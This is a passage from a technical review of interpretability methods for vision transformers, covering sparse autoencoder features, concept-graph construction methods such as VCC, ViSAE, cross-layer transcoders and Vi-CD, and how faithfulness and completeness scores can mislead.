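Pach and colleagues intervened on features in the image encoder of LLaVA, a chat model that accepts pictures. They showed LLaVA a blank white image, fixed one feature at a high value and asked for a one-word description. They measured how well the word matched the feature's top images. The average match score was 0.212 without the intervention and 0.259 with it. For comparison, random pairs of image and class name average 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. A feature's top images therefore give some indication of its effect on the output. But the effect can be broader than the feature's name, as when a "golden retriever" feature could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and some features had no clear effect. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model's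 limited ability to handle fine detail may be partly responsible.

The label "looking at" is also hard to justify because it describes a relation between two things. A feature that responds to any face in profile could easily get this label. A basic test would compare two pictures of the same dog and ball, one with the dog facing the ball and one with it facing away. Even if a feature passed this test, its single activation value would not identify who is looking at what. "Gaze" would be a safer label unless other features supply that information.

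The premise is therefore better supported for colours, textures and many object parts, whose names a person can check against a few patches, than for motions and relations. ViSAE's scene-level names are best read as hypotheses that each need a controlled test.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Even an accurate name for a feature could reflect patterns in the photographs more than anything the model has learned. A vision transformer with random weights still begins by applying a linear map to the pixels, so similar patches produce similar tokens. A dictionary trained on these tokens could well contain a feature for yellow patches, and people would find that feature interpretable even though the network had learned nothing.

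Comparing features with neurons doesn't address this objection, because both come from a trained model. A direct control would be to train the same dictionary on an untrained copy of the model and ask people to rate the two sets of features blind. Without that control, the best evidence against the objection is features that random weights seem unlikely to produce. These include the forehead feature and a feature in layer 9 of the supervised model that was active only for Granny Smith apples and combined colour and shape information from earlier layers. Interventions such as the one on "blue feathers" also help, since an untrained network has no sensible prediction to change. The features easiest to name, such as colours and edges, are therefore the weakest evidence that the model has learned anything about the world.

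Another doubt is whether retraining an autoencoder would produce the same features. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, note that two autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries from different random seeds. If a "wheel" feature appears after one run but not the next, it is hard to call it a unit of the model's computation. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) retrained autoencoders on CLIP and three similar models and found that the unstable concepts were the rare, specific ones. This is a problem for studying spatial structure, because a feature for one particular arrangement of objects would probably be rare too.

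Choi and colleagues tested when dictionaries fail by making artificial activations from known directions and checking whether each method recovered those directions. With 3,072 equally common directions, the average similarity between the TopK autoencoder's directions and the true ones was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.23 with about 9,000 directions. Existing methods also did worse when some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real images.

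Choi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates all the feature activations in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, works without an encoder. For each token, it searches for the few activations that best rebuild the token with the current dictionary, corrects their sizes, and then updates the directions. It also penalises directions that are nearly the same and active together. ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, its agreement across seeds was higher than the average of six existing methods, by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for feature activations.

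Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal dictionaries in 2025 as another way to improve stability. According to Choi and colleagues, the method requires every direction to lie within the convex hull of the data, so each is a weighted average of activations the model produced. This rules out many arbitrary solutions. But if every token with a wheel also carries information about the road, an average of those tokens will carry it too. Choi and colleagues add that published stability gains are hard to compare because dictionary size, sparsity and training differ.

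Stable features are easier to trust, and in the artificial data, methods that gave consistent results across seeds also tended to be accurate. But a method can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always merges wheels with asphalt. Success on the basic version of the artificial data does not show that a dictionary would separate things that nearly always appear together in photographs, because each direction in that data is active independently of the others.

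A larger dictionary can also split a feature such as "dog" into features for separate breeds. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so that "dog" is inactive on Dalmatians because "Dalmatian" is active instead. A missing "dog" feature is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to represent a dog. Conversely, in an early autoencoder for CLIP that hugofry described in 2024, the top images for dog features mixed many breeds, which suggested that the features did not separate breeds well.

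One response to feature splitting is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which must reconstruct the activations with a small group of features first and then with successively larger groups. This training favors keeping broad features alongside narrow ones. Pach and colleagues found that it generally produced clearer top features than an ordinary dictionary of the same size, but explained two or three percentage points less of the variance. The method doesn't identify one correct level of detail. "Dog" and "Dalmatian" may both be useful descriptions of what the model computes, in which case splitting is an error only if a reader takes the dictionary for a complete inventory.

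Finally, every dictionary leaves something out. In the four-number example, the error lies along the direction (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6), for which the dictionary has no feature. A feature for that direction would have had an activation of 1.6, higher than that of "window". In a real autoencoder, some of the error arises because the encoder estimates activations poorly, not because directions are missing. When Choi and colleagues kept a good TopK dictionary fixed and recalculated the activations for each input, the explained variance rose from 81% to 92%, but recalculation barely helped with a poor dictionary.

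Even a small remaining error may matter, since later layers may depend on it. Residual replacement graphs include the error as a separate node so that its influence remains visible. In one of these graphs, the error node from layer 2 helps activate a layer 3 feature for the left side of objects, so this spatial feature depends partly on activity that the dictionary has not explained.

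## How concepts are connected into a graph

In a concept graph, an arrow from "wheel" to "school bus" can represent different quantities. In one method, it is the share of cases in which a small push towards "wheel" moves the model closer to "school bus". In others, it is an estimated change in the class score, the measured fall in "school bus" after researchers remove "wheel", or a product of weights that can be calculated without an image. The argument for concept graphs assumes that the arrows track real influence inside the model, and whether they do depends on which quantity they represent.

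### Clusters and gradients

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) connected concepts across the layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers, before sparse features became the usual nodes. They named their graph after the connectome, a map of a brain's connections. Each graph covers one class and is built from 50 images of it.

To find the concepts, the method first clusters each image's activations at the deepest layer under study, which divides the image into regions. Within each region it then clusters the activations of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. Next it blanks out everything outside each region and runs the region through the model, so that its surroundings can't affect the result. It averages the activations over all positions and groups similar regions from the 50 images. The centre of each group is a concept and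 becomes a node in the graph.

To connect an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The direction v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards that concept. For a region x that belongs to the later concept, write h(x) for the activations at the earlier layer, f for the layers in between and q for the centre of the later concept. The sensitivity is

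S(x) = −∇‖f(h(x)) − q‖ · v

and the edge is the share of regions for which S(x) is above zero. A positive value means that adding a little of the earlier concept brings the later layer closer to the later concept. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the accompanying text describes the score in this way.) Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with different sets of random images and discard edges that are not statistically significant.

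An edge of 0.9 means that the effect had the same direction in nine out of ten regions, whatever its size. A concept that moves every region very slightly closer gets an edge of 1.0, while a concept with a strong effect on half the regions gets 0.5.

One of their graphs describes how VGG16, a convolutional network, recognises tow trucks. Nodes for wheels and asphalt in layer 8 have edges to a node for "wheel on the road" in layer 9. These edges suggest that the network builds the later concept from the earlier ones, which a list of concepts could not show. But the later concept combines an object with the surface usually found under it. In the last layer, one node covers the trucks and another covers the road, trees, people and towed cars, and both are strongly connected to the tow truck class.

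Across 50 ImageNet classes, the graphs typically narrowed to about two concepts at the end, one for the foreground and one for the background. Models differed in how much background they used. For tow trucks, over half the late concepts in ResNet50, another convolutional network, centred on the background, but only one did in the transformer MViT.

A graph of four layers took about 15 minutes to compute, and a graph of every layer took 36 hours. The method also assigns each region to exactly one concept, although a patch of a bus can be yellow, flat and part of a vehicle at once. Sparse features don't have this restriction because several can be active on the same token.

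### Tracing back from the class score

The graphs in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* use sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream as nodes, along with an error node at each layer. Edges join features in adjacent layers only.

The obvious way to measure such an edge is to ablate one feature at a time, but with thousands of features in every layer this takes too many runs. Attribution patching estimates the outcome from gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients of a single quantity with respect to all the earlier features. Multiplying a feature's gradient by the size of the planned replacement gives an estimate of the effect. For an upstream feature u and a downstream feature d, the edge is

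I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score for the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset.

Suppose "wheel" has an activation of 3 and a median of 0, each unit of "wheel" adds 0.5 to "bus", and each unit of "bus" adds 2 to the class score. The edge from "wheel" to "bus" then has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so removing "wheel" should lower the class score by 3 through its effect on "bus".

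This estimate treats the model as linear, so it can be badly wrong. For example, "bus" might stay at zero until "wheel" reaches 2 and then rise one for one. When "wheel" is at 3, "bus" is at 1 and the gradient is 1. Attribution patching predicts that removing "wheel" will lower "bus" by 3, but "bus" can only fall by 1.

The formula also includes the class score. The edge between two features can therefore be strong in a graph for "school bus" and weak in one for "traffic light", even if the first feature affects the second equally in both cases. Researchers can replace the class score with the activation of any feature they want to explain. The residual replacement study did this for a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve. The graph led from colour contrasts to lines, then to simple curves, and then to the chosen feature. Earlier researchers had found a similar progression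 in the convolutional network InceptionV1.

Images make the calculation slow because every feature has a separate activation at each of about 200 tokens. The residual replacement method averages each feature over the tokens, which leaves one node per feature. The graph therefore doesn't need a separate value for each pair of tokens. This allows the method to add up the contributions of all the downstream tokens before running a backward pass, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The calculation is then about 200 times faster, and a graph takes a few seconds per image.

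The researchers select nodes backwards from the last layer, where they keep the k features that contribute most to the class score. In each earlier layer, they keep the k features with the largest total edge weight to the ones already chosen. Previous methods for language models ranked each feature by its influence on everything downstream, including features that the finished graph would leave out.

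Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, partly because of the attention and normalisation steps. The researchers adapted LibraGrad, which removes some backward paths and rescales others so that the contributions of the features and the network's bias terms add up exactly to the output. In their tests, this improved faithfulness by up to 1.6 times. Each edge is therefore based on a corrected gradient, which may differ from the model's actual rate of change. The main analysis leaves out the bias contributions, which reflect interactions among several features.

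An accurate edge doesn't always mean that one concept helped produce another. Each layer's dictionary assigns a new node even to information that the residual stream only carries forward. A graph can therefore contain a chain of "green" nodes joined by strong edges when the model has done little more than retain the colour.

The researchers tested for this in their graph of a Granny Smith apple by comparing the directions of connected features. At all but three of the steps between layers, the strongest edges led to the features with the most similar directions. The step from layer 3 to layer 4 looked more like composition. Two layer 3 features had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 to the same layer 4 feature, where 1 means identical directions, and their sum had a similarity of 0.62. The highest similarity for any single layer 3 feature was 0.68, which is not much higher. Edges that combine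 different features are better evidence that the model builds objects from parts than the stronger edges that carry one feature forward.

### Removing one concept at a time

The ViSAE toolbox measures edges by intervention. A presentation by Li and colleagues sets out the procedure for a photograph of a school bus:

1. Encode the activations at one layer as a set of concepts, such as "sign", "vehicle", "lights" and "trees".
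2. Set one of them, for example "lights", to zero.
3. Decode the edited set back into activations.
4. Run the next transformer block on these activations.
5. Encode the output with the next layer's dictionary and record how far each concept has fallen.

If "flashing lights" falls from 4 to 1, the edge from "lights" to "flashing lights" is 3. Repeating the procedure for every active concept gives all the edges between the two layers.

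Removing a concept and running the whole next block avoids attribution patching's assumption that effects are linear. The resulting edge includes the effect of attention in that block but doesn't separate it from the effect of the MLP. Choosing a neutral value is less of a problem than it would be for a neuron, because a sparse feature is zero on most inputs. But the comparison has to start from the dictionary's reconstruction with every concept in place, because comparing with the original activations would count the dictionary's errors as effects of the missing concept.

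Removing concepts one at a time can also misjudge their influence when they work together. If "flashing lights" needs both "lights" and "vehicle", removing either could reduce its activation from 4 to 0. Each edge would then be 4, and the two would add up to 8, twice the activation they are supposed to explain. If either concept is enough without the other, removing one changes nothing and both edges are zero. ViSAE's edges therefore measure the effect of removing each concept separately and can't be added up as shares of a total.

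An edge in ViSAE ends at a concept in the next layer, whereas an edge in the residual replacement graph also depends on the class score. A large fall in "flashing lights" shows that "lights" affects that concept, but the model might still label the photograph without using either concept.

Both kinds of edge can be causal and still reflect which things tend to appear together. In the school bus graph, the final layer contains "school" and an earlier layer contains "trees". If removing "trees" lowered "school", the first concept would have a causal effect on the second inside the model, but the model could have learned that connection from photographs of schools with trees outside. Intervening on the model tests whether it uses the association, not whether trees are part of what makes a place a school.

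### A dictionary that imitates the MLPs

The methods described so far need photographs to measure an edge. Averaging over a large dataset gives a more general picture, but Chen and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that the average may still depend on the inputs. They want a graph that researchers can read from fixed weights, so they adapt the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen and colleagues used in 2025 to trace computations in language models.

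A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations that it receives. A CLT instead receives the input to each MLP and predicts its output. Write x_l for the MLP's input at layer l, y_l for its real output and ŷ_l for the prediction. E_l is the encoder for layer l, and D_j→l is the decoder from features in layer j to the MLP output in layer l:

z_l = φ(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_1→l z_1 + D_2→l z_2 + … + D_l→l z_l

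The function φ, called JumpReLU, leaves a feature's encoder score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token, unlike in a TopK autoencoder. The list of resulting activations is z_l.

The second equation makes the dictionary "cross-layer". A "yellow" feature in layer 2 has one decoder vector for the MLP output in layer 2, another for the output in layer 3, and so on up to layer 12. The feature can contribute to all of these outputs without a new "yellow" node in every layer, so a CLT graph may need fewer of the chains that appear in the residual replacement graph.

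Chen and colleagues train all the layers together to minimise

Σ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ₁ · (sparsity penalty) + λ₂ · (penalty on low scores)

For each feature, the sparsity penalty is tanh(c · length of its decoder vectors · activation). The tanh function levels off, so raising the activation of a strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty, which therefore depends mainly on how many features are active. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors so that training can't reduce it by making activations tiny and decoder vectors correspondingly long. The last term pushes the scores up so that features don't become permanently inactive.

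The dictionaries were trained on 250 million tokens from ImageNet, including both class and image tokens. This is roughly one pass through the dataset for a ViT-B/16, which has 197 tokens per image, and about four passes for a model with larger patches and 50 tokens per image. The settings chosen on one CLIP model, 6,144 features per layer and a sparsity of 35, were reused for a second CLIP model, a DINO model and a supervised model.

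For a 12-layer model, these dictionaries need 12 encoders and 78 decoders, one decoder for each permitted pair of layers. With 6,144 features and 768 numbers per token, they have about 425 million weights, roughly five times as many as the ViT-B/16 itself. Any simplicity in the final graph comes from having few features active at once and from later pruning.

Correlations in the dictionary's training data can also add edges to the graph that don't match the vision transformer's computation. A CLT is trained to predict MLP outputs, and there may be several ways to predict them correctly. Suppose the vision transformer detects a dark circle in layer 4, uses it to detect a wheel in layer 6, and uses the wheel to detect a bus in layer 8. If dark circles and buses usually appear together in the training photographs, the CLT could learn to predict the layer 8 output directly from the dark circle.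 Its graph would then have an edge that skips the wheel, even though the vision transformer uses it.

### Edges from the weights

Chen and colleagues' general graph starts from a weight between an earlier feature s and a later feature t:

w(s → t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers between s and t) · (encoder vector of t)

For each unit of its activation, s adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream in the layers before t. The encoder vector of t is the pattern that raises t's score. If s adds (1, 0.5) in one layer and (0.5, 0) in the next, the sum is (1.5, 0.5). If t's encoder vector is (2, −1), the weight is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. A negative weight means that s lowers t's score.

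The calculation doesn't require a photograph, but it covers only the direct route through the residual stream. It ignores the threshold that t must reach to become active and the rescaling of tokens before each MLP. It also has no term for attention, so it can't capture how a "wheel" feature on one patch influences a "school bus" feature on the class token. Many connections between an object's parts and the whole object may cross between tokens in this way.

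The raw weights have a second problem, which Chen and colleagues call feature interference. The 12 layers contain 73,728 features between them, but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. The features can't all have perpendicular directions, so two unrelated ones may have a large weight simply because their vectors overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active together:

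ŵ(s → t) = (share of inputs on which s and t are both active) · w(s → t)

This can reverse the order of two edges. In an imaginary collection of street photographs, let edge A run from "snow" to "school bus" and edge B from "road" to "school bus":

| Edge | Raw weight | Co-activation | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "snow" to "school bus" | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B: "road" to "school bus" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

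"Snow" has almost seven times the effect of "road" per unit of activation. But after reweighting, the edge from "road" is six times stronger because buses and roads often appear together.

Now suppose researchers keep the same vision transformer and dictionary but count co-activations on photographs taken after a snowstorm. Snow and buses appear together in 10% of them. Roads and buses also appear together in only 10%, because snow hides much of the road. Edge A becomes 0.20 and edge B becomes 0.03, which puts "snow" first again.

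Chen and colleagues describe their general graph as "input-invariant". This is true of the raw weights after training, but not of the graph's reweighted edges, which change with the images used to count co-activations. The raw weights also depend on images in a weaker sense, since the CLT learned them from ImageNet. If two models, or the same model in two studies, have different graphs, researchers need to check that the images were the same before attributing the difference to the models.

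Reweighting is still a reasonable way to summarise typical behaviour, since a strong connection has little effect on a dataset if its two features are almost never active together. In Chen and colleagues' ablation test, the reweighted edges also identified more important concepts than either the raw weights or the co-activations alone. But multiplying a connection's strength by how often its features are active together makes rarely used connections look weak. These include any that the model would use for an unusual scene, such as a toaster in a bathroom. Such scenes distinguish knowledge of objects from familiarity with common combinations, so researchers studying that distinction should report strength and co-activation separately.

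The complete graph is too large to read, since its 73,728 features allow about 2.5 billion connections between features in different layers. To extract a graph for one class, Chen and colleagues run images of that class through the model and select the most active features in the last layer. They add a few earlier features with the strongest edges to these, then repeat this step for the newly added features until there are no more to add. The images therefore affect the class graph through both the starting features and the co-activation counts.

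Chen and colleagues also add up the edges between each pair of layers to compare models. CLIP had dense connections among its deep layers, while DINO's strongest connections were in the shallow and middle layers. The supervised model relied mainly on connections between adjacent layers. They link these patterns to how the models were trained and what they do well. For example, they suggest that DINO's focus on colours and textures explains its strength at tasks that label every pixel. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them. The three models differ in how often their features are active together as well as in their weights, and all three dictionaries use settings chosen for CLIP.

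### A graph for one photograph

For a single image, Chen and colleagues use attribution patching. They run the model with its CLT and calculate, for each pair of features,

A(s → t) = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features. If "wheel" has an activation of 3 and each extra unit raises "school bus" by 0.4, the edge is 1.2. This estimates how much "school bus" would fall if "wheel" dropped to zero. It has the same straight-line assumption as the residual replacement formula, but it measures the effect on the later feature alone. The class score matters only when Chen and colleagues decide which nodes to keep.

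A feature can be active on many tokens, so this step produces many edges between the same two concepts. Chen and colleagues sum these edges and keep one node per concept. The sum can hide opposing effects. If "wheel" contributes 1.2 to "school bus" from one patch and −1.0 from another, the combined edge is only 0.2.

They then prune the graph in two stages, first keeping the features that together account for a set share of the class score, then keeping only the most influential edges among those features. In their school bus example, the graph runs from features such as "blue" and "grid" through "wheels" and "windows" to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The first stage tends to remove features that the model computes but doesn't use for the label.

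The general and single-image graphs can differ even when both are correct. Two features may have a strong edge in the general graph but none for a particular photograph, because the first feature is inactive there. Two features with a small direct weight between them may also have a large edge on one image if the gradient includes a route through attention. So we can't treat the general graph as a store of "world knowledge" and each single-image graph as a selection from it.

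### Attention heads and MLPs as nodes

Vi-CD, the method of Żukowska and colleagues, uses attention heads, MLPs, the input and the final class score as nodes, rather than labelled concepts. An edge is the contribution of one component's output to a later component's input. All the heads in a layer share a single receiving node, which keeps the search manageable. In a ViT-B this leaves about 2,000 possible edges, compared with the billions in a complete CLT graph.

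To find the edges that matter for zebras, Żukowska and colleagues run the model on a photograph x and on a copy x̃ with the zebra painted out, and record what each component u adds to the residual stream, r_u(x) or r_u(x̃). Each component v then receives

input to v = Σ r_u(x) over edges in the graph + Σ r_u(x̃) over all other edges

The search begins with every edge in the graph. Żukowska and colleagues replace one edge's value with its value from the painted copy and measure the change in the zebra score. If the change is small, they remove the edge and keep it removed while they test the rest. They use 128 correctly classified images for each class. The search is slower than attribution patching, but the model computes the effect of each change directly.

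The choice of images determines what the graph can contain. The grass behind the zebra is the same in both photographs, so an edge that carries only information about the grass has nearly the same value in both runs. Switching it changes almost nothing, and the search removes it. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want graphs of how the model recognises the object, but it makes the method poorly suited to finding out whether the model relies on the background.

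In an extreme case, a model might recognise zebras entirely from the savannah. Painting out the zebra would then barely change its score, and the search could remove almost every edge while the model still output "zebra". A reader might mistake the tiny graph for an efficient zebra detector. Checking the score on the painted copy with no edges restored would reveal the mistake.

The separation between object and background isn't perfect either. A token over the grass may also carry information about the zebra, so the graph can still contain an edge that combines the animal with its setting. The head or MLP at either end of that edge has no label showing what it combined.

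Researchers can change what the search targets by changing the pair of pictures. Żukowska and colleagues did this for typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture misleads CLIP about what the picture shows. They used the picture with the word as x and the same picture without it as x̃, and the resulting graph traced the effect of the word. To study reliance on the background, researchers could keep the zebra and replace the savannah. To study spatial structure, they would need two pictures with the same objects in different places.

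The search doesn't always return the same graph. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated it for one class with different samples of images, the graphs shared 60% to 80% of the edges in either. For two graphs with 100 edges each, 70% means about 82 shared edges. They attribute the differences to redundancy, since more than one set of connections may produce the same answer. They suggest treating the result as one of several plausible graphs, so a missing edge is weak evidence that the model never uses that connection.

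The table compares the methods on the points that matter most for objects and their arrangement.

| Method | Node | Edge | Is attention modelled? | Is position kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues, connectome | Cluster of similar image regions | Share of regions moved closer to the later concept | Only through gradients | No, averaged over positions |
| Residual replacement study | Autoencoder feature or error term | Estimated effect on the class score through the later feature | Only through gradients | No, averaged over tokens |
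| Li and colleagues, ViSAE | Named autoencoder feature | Measured fall in a next-layer concept | Included in the block, but not shown separately | Not in the graph; separate maps locate concepts |
| Chen and colleagues, general graph | CLT feature | Direct weight times co-activation | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, single-image graph | CLT feature | Activation times gradient, summed over tokens | Only indirectly | No, merged into one node per concept |
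| Żukowska and colleagues, Vi-CD | Attention head or MLP | Contribution whose replacement changes the class score | Yes, as separate heads | Used in the calculation, but not shown |

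## Whether the graphs are faithful to the model

A graph can contain an arrow from "wheel" to "school bus" even if the first concept has no effect on the second inside the vision transformer. Researchers usually check for such errors by testing the graph as a whole. They switch off everything outside it and see whether the model still gives the same output, or they switch off the graph and see what the rest of the model can do.

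### Faithfulness and completeness

Write m for the score the model gives to a class such as "school bus". With every node running, the score is m(full). With a neutral value in place of every node, it is m(empty), and with only the graph C left running, it is m(C). Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

If m(C) is 7, m(empty) is 1 and m(full) is 9, faithfulness is (7 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. The graph accounts for three quarters of the difference in m between the empty and full models.

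Completeness is the same formula applied to the model without the graph. If the remaining nodes still produce a score of 2, completeness is (2 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 0.125. Lower is better, so some researchers report 1 − completeness instead, which is 0.875 here. Completeness can reveal omissions that faithfulness doesn't. Suppose the model has two separate routes to "school bus", and either is enough. A graph of one route would have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, because the other route still works without it.

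Both scores concern a single output, so a perfectly faithful graph can omit anything that the model represents but doesn't use for the label.

These tests also check nodes better than edges. To score a concept graph, researchers keep its nodes running and replace those outside it. Every connection between the remaining nodes stays in place, whether or not the graph has an arrow there. The arrows affect the score only because the researchers used them to choose the nodes.

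### Scores for the residual replacement graphs

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports three scores for graphs of 1,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Each score is a percentage averaged over graphs of many sizes, and the table compares these scores with those for graphs of randomly chosen features.

| Score | Graph | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
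|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Selected | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| | Random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| 1 − completeness | Selected | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| | Random | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |
| Causality | Selected | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| | Random | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

The faithfulness results are strong. Much of the gain comes from correcting the gradients, since the same search scored only 74.2, 64.1 and 52.2 without the correction. The choice of nodes also matters, since the corrected method scored 61.4, 42.8 and 32.4 when it used neurons instead of sparse features.

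The completeness results look better but are much weaker evidence that the graphs are faithful. Removing a large random set of features also ruins the prediction, so random graphs score between 78 and 90, which leaves little room for a good graph to score higher.

The researchers added the causality score because the other two depend only on the final output. They ablate the graph's features in one layer and measure how much its features in later layers fall. If "bus" drops from 4 to 2 and "window" from 2 to 1.2, the falls are 50% and 40%, which average 45%. This is the study's most direct test of whether the graph tracks influence inside the model. The margin over random graphs is about 20 points, compared with 55 or more for faithfulness, so the selected features do influence one another more than random ones. But the test can't confirm any particular arrow, because it removes all the selected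 features in a layer together. If "wheel" and "yellow" are both removed, the fall in "bus" could be due to either.

Causality and faithfulness scores can diverge widely. Cross-layer attribution, an older method that Rajaram and co-authors designed for convolutional networks, selects nodes for their effect on later layers. In the residual replacement researchers' reimplementation, it scored 57.2, 54.8 and 55.1 on causality, level with their own method or slightly better, but only 56.3, 41.3 and 36.7 on faithfulness. Nodes can therefore be strongly linked to one another and still explain little of the label. High faithfulness is likewise poor evidence about the links between nodes.

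Some of the faithful activity also has no interpretation, because it comes from the error nodes. In the graph for a Granny Smith apple, the error seems to play a significant part in the step from layer 8 to layer 9, where a feature specific to Granny Smiths first appears. The graph is therefore least informative about the step where the model identifies the apple.

### What an average over sizes can hide

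The researchers scored graphs at eleven sizes, from no features to all of them, and combined the scores into an area under the curve. At the largest size, every graph is the whole model, so its faithfulness is 1 even if its features were chosen at random.

Random graphs of neurons scored between 24.7% and 25.0%. If the area was measured on a linear scale, a graph that explained nothing until it contained half the features, and then improved in a straight line, would score 25%. In that case, most of the random graphs' score probably comes from the largest sizes.

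On the same assumption, graphs small enough to read would have little effect on the average. The study's illustrated graphs keep three features per layer out of roughly three thousand, or about 0.1%. All sizes up to 1% would together account for only a hundredth of the area, so the average could be 94.1% even if a graph with three features per layer explained very little. The average is still a sensible way to compare search methods, because nobody can improve it by picking a favourable size, but judging one small graph requires that graph's own score.

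The researchers also cap each score at 1. If a graph leaves out features that count against "school bus", the class score might rise to 11, which gives a faithfulness of (11 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 1.25. The cap prevents this excess, which could otherwise offset a shortfall at another size, but it also gives a perfect score to a graph that has lost the evidence against the label. Measuring each score's distance from 1 in either direction would avoid both problems.

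### Removing concepts from the transcoder graphs

Chen and colleagues tested their general graphs by ablation. For each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they took the ten concepts with the strongest edges in the class's graph, set each one to its mean activation and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated the test with concepts chosen in three other ways.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
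|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by reweighted edge | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The random baseline is easy to beat because many of the dictionary's features are probably almost inactive on any one class. Co-activation is a harder comparison because it selects concepts that are active when the target concept is. The reweighted edges did better than co-activation in all three models, so the weights contain more information than which concepts appear together.

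The evidence is much stronger for CLIP than for DINO. CLIP lost 38 points of accuracy and the supervised model 26, but DINO lost only 14. For DINO, the reweighted edges beat the raw weights by 5 points. That difference may not mean much, because removing random concepts changed CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, and in the wrong direction. DINO might spread its evidence over more concepts, or the dictionary might suit it less well because Chen and colleagues chose the settings on CLIP, but we can't tell which from this test.

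The test also removes concepts rather than edges. A large fall shows that the concept at the start of a strong edge matters for the label, but its influence may reach the label without passing through the concept at the end. To test the edge from "wheel" to "school bus", researchers would have to remove "wheel" and measure the change in "school bus" itself, as ViSAE does for neighbouring layers. Chen and colleagues accept that their general graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

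Attention adds to this uncertainty. The edge weights in the general graph omit attention, but the ablated model still has all its attention layers. If "wheel" affects the label mainly through attention, which passes information from the wheel's patches to the class token, removing "wheel" will lower accuracy through a route that isn't in the graph. The drop would then be wrongly counted as evidence for the graph.

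Chen and colleagues evaluated their single-image method with the faithfulness and completeness formulas, again on 50 classes, averaging over the images in each class. For comparison, they built graphs from sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The transcoder graphs did better on both measures for all three models and at every graph size. On CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% for faithfulness and 22.1% for completeness. This is a good reason to prefer transcoders for the task, but scoring higher than another method doesn't establish that a graph has the right edges. Attention still affects these edges only indirectly, through the gradients.

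### Testing the edges themselves

Vi-CD, the method of Żukowska and colleagues, comes closer to testing edges, because every connection outside the graph carries activations from the copy of the image with the object painted out. The graph counts as faithful if the model performs nearly as well under this restriction as it does normally. They select edges by effect on the class score but judge the finished graph by classification accuracy, a different measure from the one the search optimised.

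On a supervised ViT-B, the graphs recovered near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG, the best competing method, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. It estimates each edge's importance from several gradients. EAP, which uses only one, did little better than removing edges at random. Results were similar on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

The failure of single gradients is a reason for caution about concept graphs, because both the residual replacement method and Chen and colleagues' single-image method rely on them. It doesn't directly refute the graphs, because their nodes are sparse features rather than attention heads, and the residual replacement method corrects its gradients first.

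Accuracy can overstate faithfulness when all the test images belong to one class, as they do here, because a graph that made the model answer "zebra" to everything would score 100%. Using the painted copies reduces this risk, since the evidence for a zebra has to come through the graph's edges.

*Certified Circuits* shows how misleading this kind of accuracy, which it calls sufficiency, can be. The paper extracted circuits for single classes and set everything else in the network to zero. On ImageNet, the full ResNet-101 identified 78% of the images correctly, ordinary circuits 83%, and the paper's own circuits 95%. On ImageNet-A, a much harder collection, the full model identified 7% and the paper's circuits 94%. A circuit that was faithful in the sense of the formula above would reproduce the model's mistakes. These circuits recognise their own class better than the model does, which may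 be useful but means they don't match the model's behaviour.

Żukowska and colleagues also tested their graphs of typographic attacks on CLIP by suppressing the effect of the written word along the graphs' edges. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on the same number of edges outside the graph didn't reduce successful attacks until the model was badly damaged.

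The contrast was smaller in a second experiment, where the attack inserted words for weapons into captions. The model wrongly retrieved a manipulated caption for 11.68% of images. Intervening on the graphs' edges reduced this to about 5%, but intervening on random edges also reduced it, to about 9%, so the graphs can't be credited with the whole improvement. Still, these experiments are better evidence of influence than a faithfulness score, because they test predictions about what a change inside the model will do. They can't supply a concept name for each node.

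### Activations that no photograph would produce

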